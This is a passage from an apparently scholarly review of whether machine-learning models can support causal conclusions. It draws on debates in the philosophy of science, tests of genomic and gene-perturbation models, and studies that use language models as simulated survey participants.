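The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch is more optimistic. In *Big Data* (2021), Pietsch argues that the most successful algorithms carry out a version of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares cases that are alike except in one circumstance to see whether the outcome differs. Pietsch holds that if the data include every variable that might matter and cover all the relevant combinations, these comparisons identify causes without anyone having to assume beforehand which variable affects which. On this view, the algorithms' success at predicting outcomes and guiding interventions is evidence that they have found causes.

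Pietsch's conditions rule out both the missing severity and the missing patients. Galli replies in *Causal Inference from Big Data?* that even data that met them perfectly would leave the causes undetermined. Suppose two circumstances always occur together, and the outcome occurs exactly when they do. One may produce the outcome while the other is a by-product, or the two may form a causal chain leading to the outcome, in either order. Galli draws six causal structures that fit these observations. Collecting more cases wouldn't help if the true structure never produces one circumstance without the other.

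Pietsch has suggested recording when each thing happened. Galli considers this ad hoc, and useless for surveys that record everything at one moment. That seems a little harsh, since dates would show whether the treatment had made patients severely ill. But dates can't distinguish a cause of an outcome from an early by-product of whatever caused the outcome, such as a barometer's fall before a storm.

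On the argument from success, Galli points out that prediction doesn't require causes, because a by-product of the cause can also predict the outcome. Pietsch calls the link between by-product and outcome an "indirect causal connection", and so counts knowing it as a kind of causal knowledge. Galli objects that such knowledge doesn't show which interventions will work.

Galli's example is a breast cancer study in which Sammut and colleagues trained a model to predict who would respond to chemotherapy, then validated it on separate data. Doctors could use the predictions to offer trials of new drugs to patients unlikely to benefit from the standard ones. But suppose the model showed that three signalling pathways were overactive in resistant tumours. Each might drive the tumour's growth or merely accompany it, and researchers would need experiments to find out which to target.

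Galli's argument is the stronger one on prediction. The hospital model without severity predicts as well as its inputs allow, yet its estimate of the effect has the wrong sign. Success at choosing interventions would be stronger evidence, but someone would have to try the interventions to show it.

### Learning the causal graph

Buijsman thinks algorithms can do part of the work of causal inference if people design them for it. Some of these algorithms start with a graph that links every variable to every other, then remove the link between any two variables that tests show to be independent once others are held fixed. This often leaves the direction of some links unknown. For example, if *X* affects *Y* only through *Z*, then *X* and *Y* are independent among cases with the same *Z*, but the same is true if *Y* affects *X* only through *Z*.

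Other algorithms score whole graphs by how well they fit the data and return the best one. They always give a complete answer, but nothing guarantees that it is correct. Buijsman describes a method that trains neural networks to imitate the data under different candidate graphs. In 100 runs on one dataset, the method found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It included the same false arrow in 95 of the runs.

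Once someone has supplied a graph, machine learning can help estimate the size of an effect. In double machine learning, one model predicts the treatment and another predicts the outcome, both from the other inputs, and the analyst compares the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. Among severe patients in the original hospital, 80% receive the treatment and 42% die. A treated severe patient therefore has a treatment value of 1, which is 0.2 above the predicted 0.8, and the death rate among such patients is 0.02 below the predicted 0.42. Dividing −0.02 by 0.2 gives −0.10, the true effect for severe patients. The same steps give −0.05 for mild patients, and a regression on the residuals of all patients gives −0.075.

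Averaging the predictions of a perfect model that has severity as an input gave the right answer. Buijsman therefore goes too far in saying that standard predictive models can't be used to estimate causal effects in this way, on the grounds that they ignore how the other inputs influence the treatment. But the warning is fair for real models, which can attribute some of the effect of severity to the treatment if they handle severity slightly wrongly. If nobody recorded severity, double machine learning fails too.

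Researchers have also begun to extract simple causal equations from networks that other people trained only to predict. One set of equations, with at most two intermediate variables, matched a seven-billion-parameter language model's answers 85% of the time when the task was to decide whether a price fell within a given range. When a network's inputs stand for physical quantities, Buijsman suggests treating the extracted equations as candidate explanations of the phenomenon. But equations extracted from the pneumonia model would still show asthma lowering the risk of death. The mistake would be easier to notice in the equations, but doctors would still have to correct it from their own knowledge.

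### Predicting interventions without causal knowledge

So far, we have assumed that we need causal knowledge to predict what an intervention will do. The standard argument is that a barometer lets us predict a storm, but moving its needle won't improve the weather. Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, find the assumption very plausible but deny that it justifies a rule that machine learning in epidemiology must always use causal inference.

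Some people defend such a rule by defining any claim about what would happen under an intervention as a causal claim. Broadbent and Grote answer that a model which made such predictions correctly would then count as having made causal inferences, however it reached them, so the definition doesn't forbid anything. They also don't think science should rest on a theory of what causation is, since philosophers still disagree about that. If nobody can tell why a model works, there is reason for caution, but doctors already use anaesthetics without fully understanding them. And if looking for causes is usually the most practical way to find useful interventions, researchers can usually do it without a rule that forbids the alternatives.

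Broadbent and Grote also worry that causal graphs make researchers fix their variables too early. Obesity may turn out to be several conditions. Being obese and avoiding exercise may each cause the other, and the standard graphs don't allow such loops. A model allowed to form its own categories might recommend an odd mixture of food prices, exercise and television programming that worked, although nobody could say why. They acknowledge that no such public-health application existed when they wrote. Their nearest example was a DeepMind model that predicted acute kidney injury from the records of US veterans and would have prompted doctors to observe the patient in 2.7% of cases.

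This is a good argument against a ban, but it gives no reason to believe a particular prediction. Broadbent and Grote suggest that people could come to trust an opaque model because of its track record. But the hospital model without severity would predict very well as long as doctors kept choosing whom to treat in the same way, and it would still be wrong about what would happen if they treated everyone. The relevant track record is how well the model predicted the results of interventions that somebody then carried out, and checking that requires interventional data.

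Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem that gives the optimists more support. It concerns agents that make decisions and are judged by their regret, which is how far their results fall short of the best possible. Researchers already knew that an accurate causal model is enough for an agent to adapt when conditions change. Richens and Everitt proved the converse, that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data if it keeps its regret below some bound across a large enough set of changes in conditions. If the agent has no regret, the model is exact. They also show that an observer can recover the causal model by watching how the agent's choices change with the conditions.

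So a sufficiently adaptable system does have causal knowledge, even if nobody designed it to. But this adaptability is much harder to achieve than accurate prediction under one set of conditions. An agent trained only on the original hospital's records of treatment and death would behave the same at the hospital where the treatment is harmful, because the two hospitals' records are the same. Always treating would add 0.15 to every patient's risk at the second hospital, while never treating would deny patients at the original hospital an average reduction of 0.075. To do well at both, the agent would need information that distinguishes them, such as the result of assigning the treatment at random. The theorem is therefore consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem.

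### Questions to ask of a training set

Most datasets don't come with this kind of information. Wilke (2026), in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, proposes building datasets that do, by including in each record a simulation of the case it describes. Given a photograph of a metal bracket, for instance, software would estimate its shape and material, simulate how it bears a load, and rerun the simulation as if the bracket were stainless steel. Wilke notes that the causal answers are exact only for the simulation, and apply to the real bracket only if the software estimated its shape and material correctly.

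With ordinary records, anyone who wants to treat a change of input as a causal effect has to ask:

- Who or what decided which people got the treatment? If it was a coin toss, most of the difficulties disappear. In the New Zealand records it was doctors.
- Does the model receive everything that influenced both that decision and the outcome? The New Zealand equations don't, because earlier high blood pressure is missing.
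- When did somebody record each of the other inputs? Anything recorded after the treatment began may be an effect of it. A blood-pressure reading from a patient who is already on the pills is an obvious example.
- Do the records contain enough people of each kind both with and without the treatment? It is better to count them than to rely on the model's accuracy, which says nothing about combinations that never occur.
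- Over which people is the researcher averaging the predictions? At the original hospital, the same perfect model gives −0.075 over all patients and +0.15 if she averages over treated and untreated patients separately.
- Will people use the answer to change the policy that produced the records? A model that predicts deaths from pneumonia correctly while every patient with asthma goes to intensive care may be badly wrong once some of them stay at home.

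## A test case from genetics: predicting what a mutation or a silenced gene does

Biologists can silence hundreds of genes in one experiment on cells in a dish and measure what happens, whereas a hospital can't withhold treatment from half its patients just to check a model. Genetics is therefore a good place to test how often a change made inside a trained model has the same effect as the real change.

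A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA shows how active the gene is. Some models predict this activity from a DNA sequence, and a researcher can imitate a mutation by changing a letter in the sequence she gives the model. Other models predict how the activity of all the genes in a cell would change if she silenced one of them.

### Changing one letter

In-silico mutagenesis means mutating DNA inside a model. With Enformer, a neural network that predicts gene activity and other laboratory measurements from DNA, it works like this:

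1. Take the DNA around the point where the cell starts copying a gene. Enformer reads 196,608 letters at a time.
2. Run the model and record the predicted activity in the tissue of interest.
3. Replace one letter, say an A with a G, leave the rest alone, and run the model again.
4. Compare the two predictions. For gene activity, the newer model AlphaGenome reports the logarithm of their ratio, as *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* explains. Zero means no change, and a negative score means that the mutation makes the gene less active.
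5. Repeat for as many other letters as needed.

Each letter has three alternatives, so one Enformer input has 589,824 possible single-letter mutations. The score for each mutation is its exact causal effect on the program's output. Whether this matches the effect on a cell depends on the model's training data. Enformer's training examples came from different places in the reference genome, a standard human DNA sequence, so they never included the same place with two different letters.

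Comparing places in the genome can mislead a model, much as comparing patients can. If a DNA pattern that has no effect on gene activity usually occurs beside one that raises it, a model may wrongly predict that deleting the first pattern would lower activity.

Comparing people has a different problem, because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. A variant that has no effect on a gene's activity can still be associated with it if a nearby variant does affect it. Enformer can't have learned such associations, since it was trained on only one human genome.

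### Testing the models on people

In 2023 two groups tested whether these models could explain why the same gene is more active in one person than in another. Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, used the genomes of 839 people and measurements of gene activity in their brains. They first tested whether Enformer could tell the more active genes from the less active ones using the reference genome. It did fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58 between predicted and average measured activity over 13,397 genes.

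Sasse and colleagues then gave Enformer each person's own DNA. For a gene called *DDX11*, the correlation across people between predicted and real activity was 0.85. In-silico mutagenesis traced the predictions to a single letter, which a separate statistical analysis had also identified as the cause. But over 6,825 genes the average correlation was 0.01. The predictions were significantly related to real activity for 598 genes, and for 195 of those the relationship was backwards, with Enformer predicting higher activity in the people who had less. Among 184 genes for which earlier work had identified a causal variant, the predictions were backwards for 80, not much better than random guessing.

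Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, found the same with 421 other people, 3,259 genes and four models, including Enformer. Within one person, Enformer's predictions ranked the genes by activity reasonably well, with an average rank correlation of 0.55. For one gene across different people, the correlations between predicted and real activity centred near zero for all four models. The models often disagreed about direction, but they agreed better about the strength of these correlations, ignoring sign. Their predictions seem to reflect that a variant matters, but not whether it raises or lowers activity.

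Nobody edited these people's DNA, so the tests compare the models' predictions for altered sequences with observational data. This is less of a weakness than it sounds because Huang and colleagues gave each model all of a person's single-letter variants near the gene, so they didn't need to know which variant was the cause. Laboratories can also make altered sequences and measure their activity directly in reporter assays, but these take the DNA out of its normal surroundings in the genome.

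PrediXcan, an older method, fits a separate linear formula for each gene to the variants of many people. Sasse and colleagues compared it with Enformer on 1,570 genes. PrediXcan made significant predictions for 921 of them, all in the right direction, and Enformer for 162, so the variants held information that Enformer missed. This doesn't show that PrediXcan is the better guide to what a mutation does, because its formula may give weight to a harmless variant near the causal one, and it can't predict the effect of a variant missing from its training data.

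Sasse and colleagues found that five or fewer variants accounted for most of the differences in Enformer's predictions for 85% of the 256 genes they examined. Where the predictions were backwards, Enformer had almost always predicted the opposite of these variants' observed effects in people. A much simpler network that they trained on the reference genome made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that the errors came more from the training data than from Enformer's design.

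### Longer inputs and more genomes

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts thousands of kinds of measurement, some of them letter by letter. The longer input could help, because distant DNA seems to matter more for differences between people than for differences between genes. But a model may not use all of its input, and Enformer relied mainly on DNA close to the gene. AlphaGenome was also trained on the human and mouse genomes, not on the genomes of many people, so like Enformer it had no comparisons between people to learn from.

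A more direct remedy is to train on many people's genomes. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025) report in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction* that this helps. But when Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) further trained a model called Variformer on personal genomes, in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, its predictions improved for people outside its training data but not for new genes. Variformer therefore seems to have learned which variants matter near particular genes, as PrediXcan does, rather than a general rule for predicting the effect of a changed DNA letter.

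The good scores across genes may also have been less impressive than they looked. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues found that these scores mostly reflect whether a gene is on or off in a tissue (*Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that personalised prediction was still "far from solved" for disease research.

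Some ways of scoring variants would hide errors of direction. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026), for instance, scores variants by the absolute difference between the two predictions from its models. That is reasonable for finding variants that matter, but a doctor who wanted to know whether a mutation made a gene too active or not active enough would need the sign of the difference.

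### Silencing a gene

Biologists can reduce a gene's activity with CRISPR interference and then measure the activity of every other gene in each cell. If a model could predict the results, biologists could skip many of these experiments.

Several models are first trained on data from large collections of unperturbed cells, and some researchers then simulate silencing a gene by setting its activity to zero. But if one gene switches on two others, it confounds the relationship between them in these data, so a model may wrongly predict that silencing one of the two lowers the other.

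In practice, researchers usually train such models further on real perturbations before testing them. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five models pretrained on large collections of cells and two other deep-learning models. Their first test used data from an experiment that made 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes more active, instead of silencing them. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. They did this for five random splits of the pairs.

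The rival was a sum. If **y**ᴬ and **y**ᴮ are the measured activities of all the genes after changing A or B alone, and **y**⁰ is their activity in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale, the prediction for the pair is

**ŷ** = **y**ᴬ + **y**ᴮ − **y**⁰.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured error as the distance between predicted and observed activity over the 1,000 most active genes, √Σ(ŷ − y)². Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than the sum.

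The sum can't predict interactions, where changing two genes together has a different effect from adding their separate effects. Suppose changing A raises some gene's expression by 1 unit and changing B raises it by 0.5, but changing both raises it by only 0.8 instead of 1.5. None of the models predicted interactions better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells. For most genes, three of the models each gave the same prediction regardless of which genes the experimenters had changed.

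Another test asked for the effects of silencing genes that the models had never seen silenced. The baselines were the average activity over all the perturbations in the training data, and a linear model,

**Y** ≈ **GWP**ᵀ + **b**.

**Y** has a row for each measured gene and a column for each silenced gene. **G** describes each measured gene with a few numbers, **P** does the same for each silenced gene, **W** determines how the two sets of numbers combine, and **b** is the average. The model predicts the effect of silencing a new gene when that gene's numbers are put into **P**. On three datasets from two types of cell, no deep-learning model consistently beat either the linear model or the average.

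Earlier tests of the models make that result less surprising. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) introduced one of the models and compared it with another deep-learning model, a network method and the assumption that nothing changes. The average is a much harder baseline to beat, because many perturbations change a cell in similar ways.

### What to measure

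Defenders can reply that the average is a misleading baseline because it scores well by capturing the shared response but can't help a biologist choose which of two genes to silence. *Systema* (2025) found that averages of this kind performed about as well as three published models on ten datasets. A measure that rewards the shared response so heavily may not show whether a model has learned anything about particular genes.

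The test data may also have put some models at a disadvantage. All four datasets came from cancer cell lines. The makers of one model, Geneformer, had left such cells out of its training because they carry many mutations. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they didn't remove experiments in which the intervention might have failed. They did ask the models' makers to check their code.

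Other measures also have faults. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest in which teams predicted the effects of silencing genes in human embryonic stem cells. One score measured whether a prediction was closer to the results of the right experiment than to those of the others. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, teams could raise this score by making all their predicted changes larger. Almost every entry had a larger average error per gene than the baseline. The winning team combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data.

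*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that the large pretrained models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Its advice to choose the measure by the intended use seems right, because someone looking for a gene to silence needs a good ranking of candidates and may not care about the average error over thousands of genes.

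### Results from late 2026

The second Virtual Cell Challenge was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict the effects of silencing genes in cell lines for which they had no perturbation data, only measurements of untreated cells and a list of genes. They could train on any other data. Arc used three cell lines for a public leaderboard and another three for the final test. It combined six measures into one score.

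Illumina (2026), which makes DNA-sequencing machines, announced in November that it had won Arc's virtual cell competition. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives its score as 0.44, against 0.33 for FlowState, a team of two independent researchers. The leading teams whose methods are known all started with results from real experiments that had silenced the same genes in other cells, then adjusted those results for the new cells. Public data from one cell line covered 277 of the 300 test genes. Even the third-placed team, which had a model trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with earlier experiments.

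Arc's analysis found that the models had carried over what cells have in common and missed much of what makes each type different. When biologists silenced the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the responses predicted by the ten best models on the leaderboard cells had similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. Silencing a gene typically caused significant changes in 22 to 44 others, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said the models still added little to what one could learn by looking up the measurement in another cell line.

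A newer model does better than the average response. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that Google DeepMind and others trained on 564 million cell profiles and then on 15,905 perturbations, including drugs and silenced genes. It learns to predict how each response differs from the average, so it isn't rewarded for reproducing the average. Repeats of the same experiment don't agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can score. Across 32 tests on held-out data, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average and 31% for the best published model covering a similar range of perturbations.

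So the 2025 finding that deep learning doesn't beat simple baselines no longer holds in general, but the improvement is uneven. For genes that CellGemma had not seen silenced, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.45 in one leukaemia cell line, against 0.34 for the average. In the stem cells from the first Virtual Cell Challenge, it was 0.16 against 0.11. Wang and colleagues didn't compare CellGemma with the winners of the second Challenge.

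### Whether interventional data made the difference

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also compared what models gain from the two kinds of training data. They took the gene descriptions that two models had learned, mostly from unperturbed cells, and used them as **G** in the linear model. This version beat the average but did not consistently beat the linear model that learned **G** from the test's own training data. When they then took **P** from experiments that had silenced genes in a different cell line, the linear model consistently beat everything else.

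This agrees with Pearl's argument that observation alone doesn't settle what an intervention will do, but it is a weak test of that argument. The perturbation data often included the result of silencing the same gene in another type of cell. Such a near-copy of the answer would help even if interventional data were no better in general, and the predictions were more accurate for genes that were more similar in the two cell lines. The unperturbed data also entered the model as **G** and the perturbation data as **P**, so the comparison changed both the kind of data and how the model used it.

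The Challenge results don't distinguish between the explanations either. Illumina may have won by so much because it had its own data from perturbation experiments in more than 200 cell lines, but it also used different statistics from the other teams. FlowState came second using only public data, after converting 222 datasets from 128 studies to a common format.

A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, once on perturbed cells and once on an equal number of unperturbed cells. Both sets would contain the same cell types from the same laboratory, and the perturbed set would exclude every experiment on the genes to be tested. If training on perturbed cells still led to better predictions, the model would have learned something from the interventions that it could apply to a new one.

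## When the inputs are words: experiments on simulated people

A simulated participant is a language model that a researcher prompts to answer as a person would in a survey or experiment. The researcher has to describe in words both the people she wants to study and what happens to them, whereas a biologist using a model of a cell has an input for each gene and so at least knows which quantity she has changed.

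Suppose she wants to know whether a short message about flooding makes people more willing to support a carbon tax. She would typically proceed like this:

1. Write a persona, such as a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican.
2. Choose at random whether the prompt also includes the message.
3. Ask the model, in that role, to rate its support for the tax from 0 to 100.
4. Repeat this with many personas, often copied from a real survey so that the mix of ages, incomes and opinions matches the country's.
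5. Subtract the average rating without the message from the average with it.

Some researchers include far more detail in the persona, such as a real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcript. They call the result a digital twin and use it to predict what that person would say.

The researcher doesn't strictly need the random choice in step 2, because she can run every persona both ways, as with the New Zealand equations. With either method, the difference shows that the message changed the output. To learn about people from this difference, she also needs the two prompts to represent the same people in the same circumstances, apart from the message. Copying the persona word for word into both prompts doesn't guarantee this.

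### What else changes with the price

Gui and Toubia (2023) used groceries to demonstrate the problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They chose 40 products sold by Walmart and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They then told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, that it was a customer looking at the product at one of these prices, and asked it to fill in a detail that the prompt left out. When the product's price was higher, the model filled in a higher price for the customer's previous purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date.

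In an experiment on people, the researcher sets today's price at random, which can't change what a customer paid last month. A simulated customer has no past except what the prompt suggests. In ordinary text, a high price for cola tends to go with an expensive shop, so raising the price in the prompt may also change the past it suggests. Pearl illustrated this difference between seeing a price and setting it with a shop's sales records.

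The simulated answers at each price therefore reflect the circumstances that usually go with that price, much as the predictions of the hospital model without severity reflected which patients doctors usually treated. Drawing the price at random doesn't prevent this, because the model links the price to everything the prompt leaves out, and it does so after the draw.

Suppose shoppers buy a cola only if it costs no more than the rival brand. If the rival costs $5, raising the cola's price from $5 to $8 ends all sales. But if the model answers the $8 prompt as if the rival also cost $8, the simulated shoppers keep buying, and the price seems to have no effect.

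Gui and Toubia compared the model's answers with a survey of about 1,000 Americans, who saw the same products at random prices and said whether they would buy them. As the price rose, fewer people said yes. The simulated customers became more likely to buy as the price first rose, and less likely only at higher prices. This pattern remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

### Holding everything else fixed

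An obvious remedy is to add more detail to the prompt. Demographic details improved the simulated demand curve without fully repairing it. Stating the competitor's price caused a new problem. For example, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor's product and refused if it cost even slightly more. Real shoppers often ignore the competitor's price, but mentioning it in the prompt makes simulated customers treat it as important.

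Researchers who study people can record such details and adjust for them afterwards, without drawing anyone's attention to them. With a simulated customer, every added detail can affect the decision. When Gui and Toubia gradually increased the number of characteristics they gave the model about each customer from 14 to 30, its predictions improved at first and then got worse.

Their preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. Researchers usually don't tell human participants what varies between conditions, and most simulations have copied this practice. In the new prompt, they tell the model that a customer is answering a survey, that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer doesn't know this. The average error fell for every model they tried, by 1% to more than 60%.

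Gui and Toubia explain the improvement by saying that the usual prompt is ambiguous. It could refer to what customers do when a shop happens to charge $8, or to what they would do if an experimenter set the price at $8. The correct answers differ, so no model can get both right from the same words. This seems right, so better models alone won't solve the problem.

The evidence for the remedy is less clear, because the new prompt changes several things at once. It tells the model to be an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, whereas the old prompt told it to be a customer. It also gives the range of prices, whose midpoint is the regular price. Either change might improve the predictions even if the prompt didn't mention randomisation. In the 2023 version of the paper, Gui and Toubia also acknowledged that the estimate depends on the experimental design the prompt describes.

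Before further training, GPT-4o mini's predicted share of buyers was off by an average of 0.532 with the usual prompt and 0.397 with the new one. Always guessing one half would have been more accurate than the usual prompt, since that guess can never be off by more than 0.5. Training the model on people's answers about other kinds of product cut the error to 0.134 with the usual prompt and 0.113 with the new one, so real data helped much more than better wording.

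### Whether a sentence can be social pressure

Even if the researcher changes only what she meant to change, the prompt may not create the experience she names it after. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a prompt that begins "Everyone agrees with X" and then asks for the model's opinion. If the model now agrees with X more often, it may be because agreement usually follows such sentences in the text it learned from, whereas a person might agree from a wish to belong or a fear of exclusion. The sentence does affect the output, but calling that effect conformity is a further claim.

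Lin makes a similar point about outcomes. ChatGPT reached expert-level scores on a test of emotional awareness. This shows that it can write well about emotions, but the test was meant to measure how aware people are of them.

Many experiments on people also consist of a sentence on a screen, and nobody can be sure the sentence creates any pressure. But there is plenty of other evidence that people fear exclusion, and none of it applies to a language model.

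How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) is baffled by the enthusiasm for simulated respondents but distinguishes measuring from forecasting. A measurement has to be of something that exists, while a forecaster can use any model that works. A model that feels no pressure might still forecast how many people will give in to it, but it is poor evidence for a theory of why they do.

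Trivial changes of wording can also produce effects. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg, who found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that language models had shown. Researchers can vary the labels and average the results. They can also cross factors that would otherwise vary together. Li and Qi simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and American participants in English, so any difference could have come from either language or nationality. Running both nationalities in both languages would have separated the two effects.

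The 2025 paper *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports notable differences between people's answers and the models' after slight changes of wording that greatly changed the meaning. The differences appeared even with Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained specifically on the results of psychological experiments.

### How simulations compare with experiments on people

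Researchers can test a model by having it simulate experiments whose human results they know, then comparing the results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test. It covered 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and the effects predicted this way had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters.

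A correlation shows whether larger predictions go with larger effects, but not whether the predictions are the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, according to Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology who discussed the version of the paper later published in *Nature*.

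Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend simulated participants and quote the correlations after adjusting for measurement error. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.82 for GPT-3.5, and 0.25 and −0.09 for two versions of the older GPT-3, so predictions improved quickly from one generation of models to the next. But members of the public reached 0.84, which suggests that most of these effects were fairly easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues point out that nobody reported how GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

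In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used three language models to simulate 156 experiments from psychology and management journals. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The simulated effects were typically two to three times as large as the original ones. When the original study had found no significant effect, the simulation still produced one in 68% to 83% of cases.

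Together, these rates are less encouraging than the first one alone. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 experiments, half of which would show an effect in people. If the simulation gives significant results for 77% of the experiments with a real effect and 75% of those without one, both within the ranges that Cui and colleagues found, she gets about 38 significant results from each half. She could then learn almost nothing from a significant result about whether people would show an effect, although its direction might still be informative if they did.

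Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect real effects, and Cui and colleagues note that simulated answers are less noisy. But a researcher can generate as many answers as she likes, and with enough answers even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Lin warns against treating a thousand answers from one model as if they came from a thousand independent people. This is the same mistake as counting every test question as a separate training run.

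Simulations also did worse on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, where the share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77% to 42% (cited in Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*). A high overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how a simulation will do on a particular topic.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers often can't check a simulated effect directly because nobody has run the experiment on real people, so they check whether the simulated answers resemble those that people give in ordinary surveys. But an effect is a difference between two averages, and it can be right when both averages are wrong. If a model rates everyone's support for a carbon tax 20 points too high, with or without the message, the errors cancel. If it rates support 5 points too high with the message and 5 points too low without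 it, its answers are closer to real ones, but the effect is wrong by 10 points.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used an experiment that compared 11 ways of influencing views and behaviour on climate change among 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small language models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act, all on a scale of 0 to 100.

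The models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, hardly worse than two standard regressions fitted to human data, which missed by 23 or 24. But the models missed the average treatment effects by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

Li and Ji then tried to improve the prompts using only data from people who had received no treatment, as a researcher without experimental data would have to. Adding examples of how similar people had answered made the individual answers more accurate but the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to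 their behaviour, improved the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations, but didn't consistently make the individual answers more accurate.

Action was the hardest outcome to predict, partly because people often don't act on their beliefs. Among the human participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's answers it was 0.39, or 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the predicted beliefs generally moved in the expected direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern.

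These were cheap models and already dated when the paper appeared, so the size of the errors may not apply to newer ones. The lack of a link between the two kinds of accuracy is harder to dismiss, because other work suggests the same thing. Hullman and colleagues describe digital twins, made by Toubia and others, that predicted people's answers 88% as well as those people's own repeated answers did. According to Gui and Toubia, the same twins reproduced only about half of the treatment effects in 11 experiments.

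### Simulated groups

Most of these tests simulate people who answer alone. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, posted at the end of November, simulated people who talk to each other first. They took three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues had published in 2022:

- In the first, participants choose how to respond to an epidemic, and the options describe either lives saved or lives lost.
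- In the second, they judge whether another country meant to cause a military incident, which did or didn't kill people.
- In the third, they evaluate a proposal that comes either from an adversary or from another source.

The human data covered 760 people who decided alone, 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which advisers spoke to a leader. In the simulated groups, a separate copy of GPT-4o played each member, using a persona from the original survey. The copies exchanged messages in rounds and then decided privately. Zhu and colleagues took the median answer as the group's decision in groups of equals, and the leader's answer in groups with a leader.

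For people deciding alone, the simulations matched the human results in all three experiments, showing an effect in the first two and no clear effect in the third. Without personas, the model also showed an effect in the third. For groups, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. When Zhu and colleagues also required agreement on statistical significance, four of the six matched.

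With only six comparisons, someone tossing a coin for each direction would get at least five right about 11% of the time. The best case is the epidemic experiment, where describing the options in terms of lives lost made both people and simulations take more risks in all three settings.

The study gives no support for using simulations to find out who responds most to a treatment. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic. The human and simulated results agreed in 91 of them (84%), but in all 91 neither showed a significant pattern. Six patterns appeared only among people, eleven only in the simulations, and none in both. Zhu and colleagues recommend the method for deciding which treatments to test on real groups, a much less demanding use.

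### Studies the model may have read

GPT-4o came out two years after Kertzer and colleagues published their results, and the epidemic problem is a version of one of the best-known experiments in psychology. The model may therefore have learned the results from its training text. That might well make its predictions right, but success on experiments covered in its training text is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

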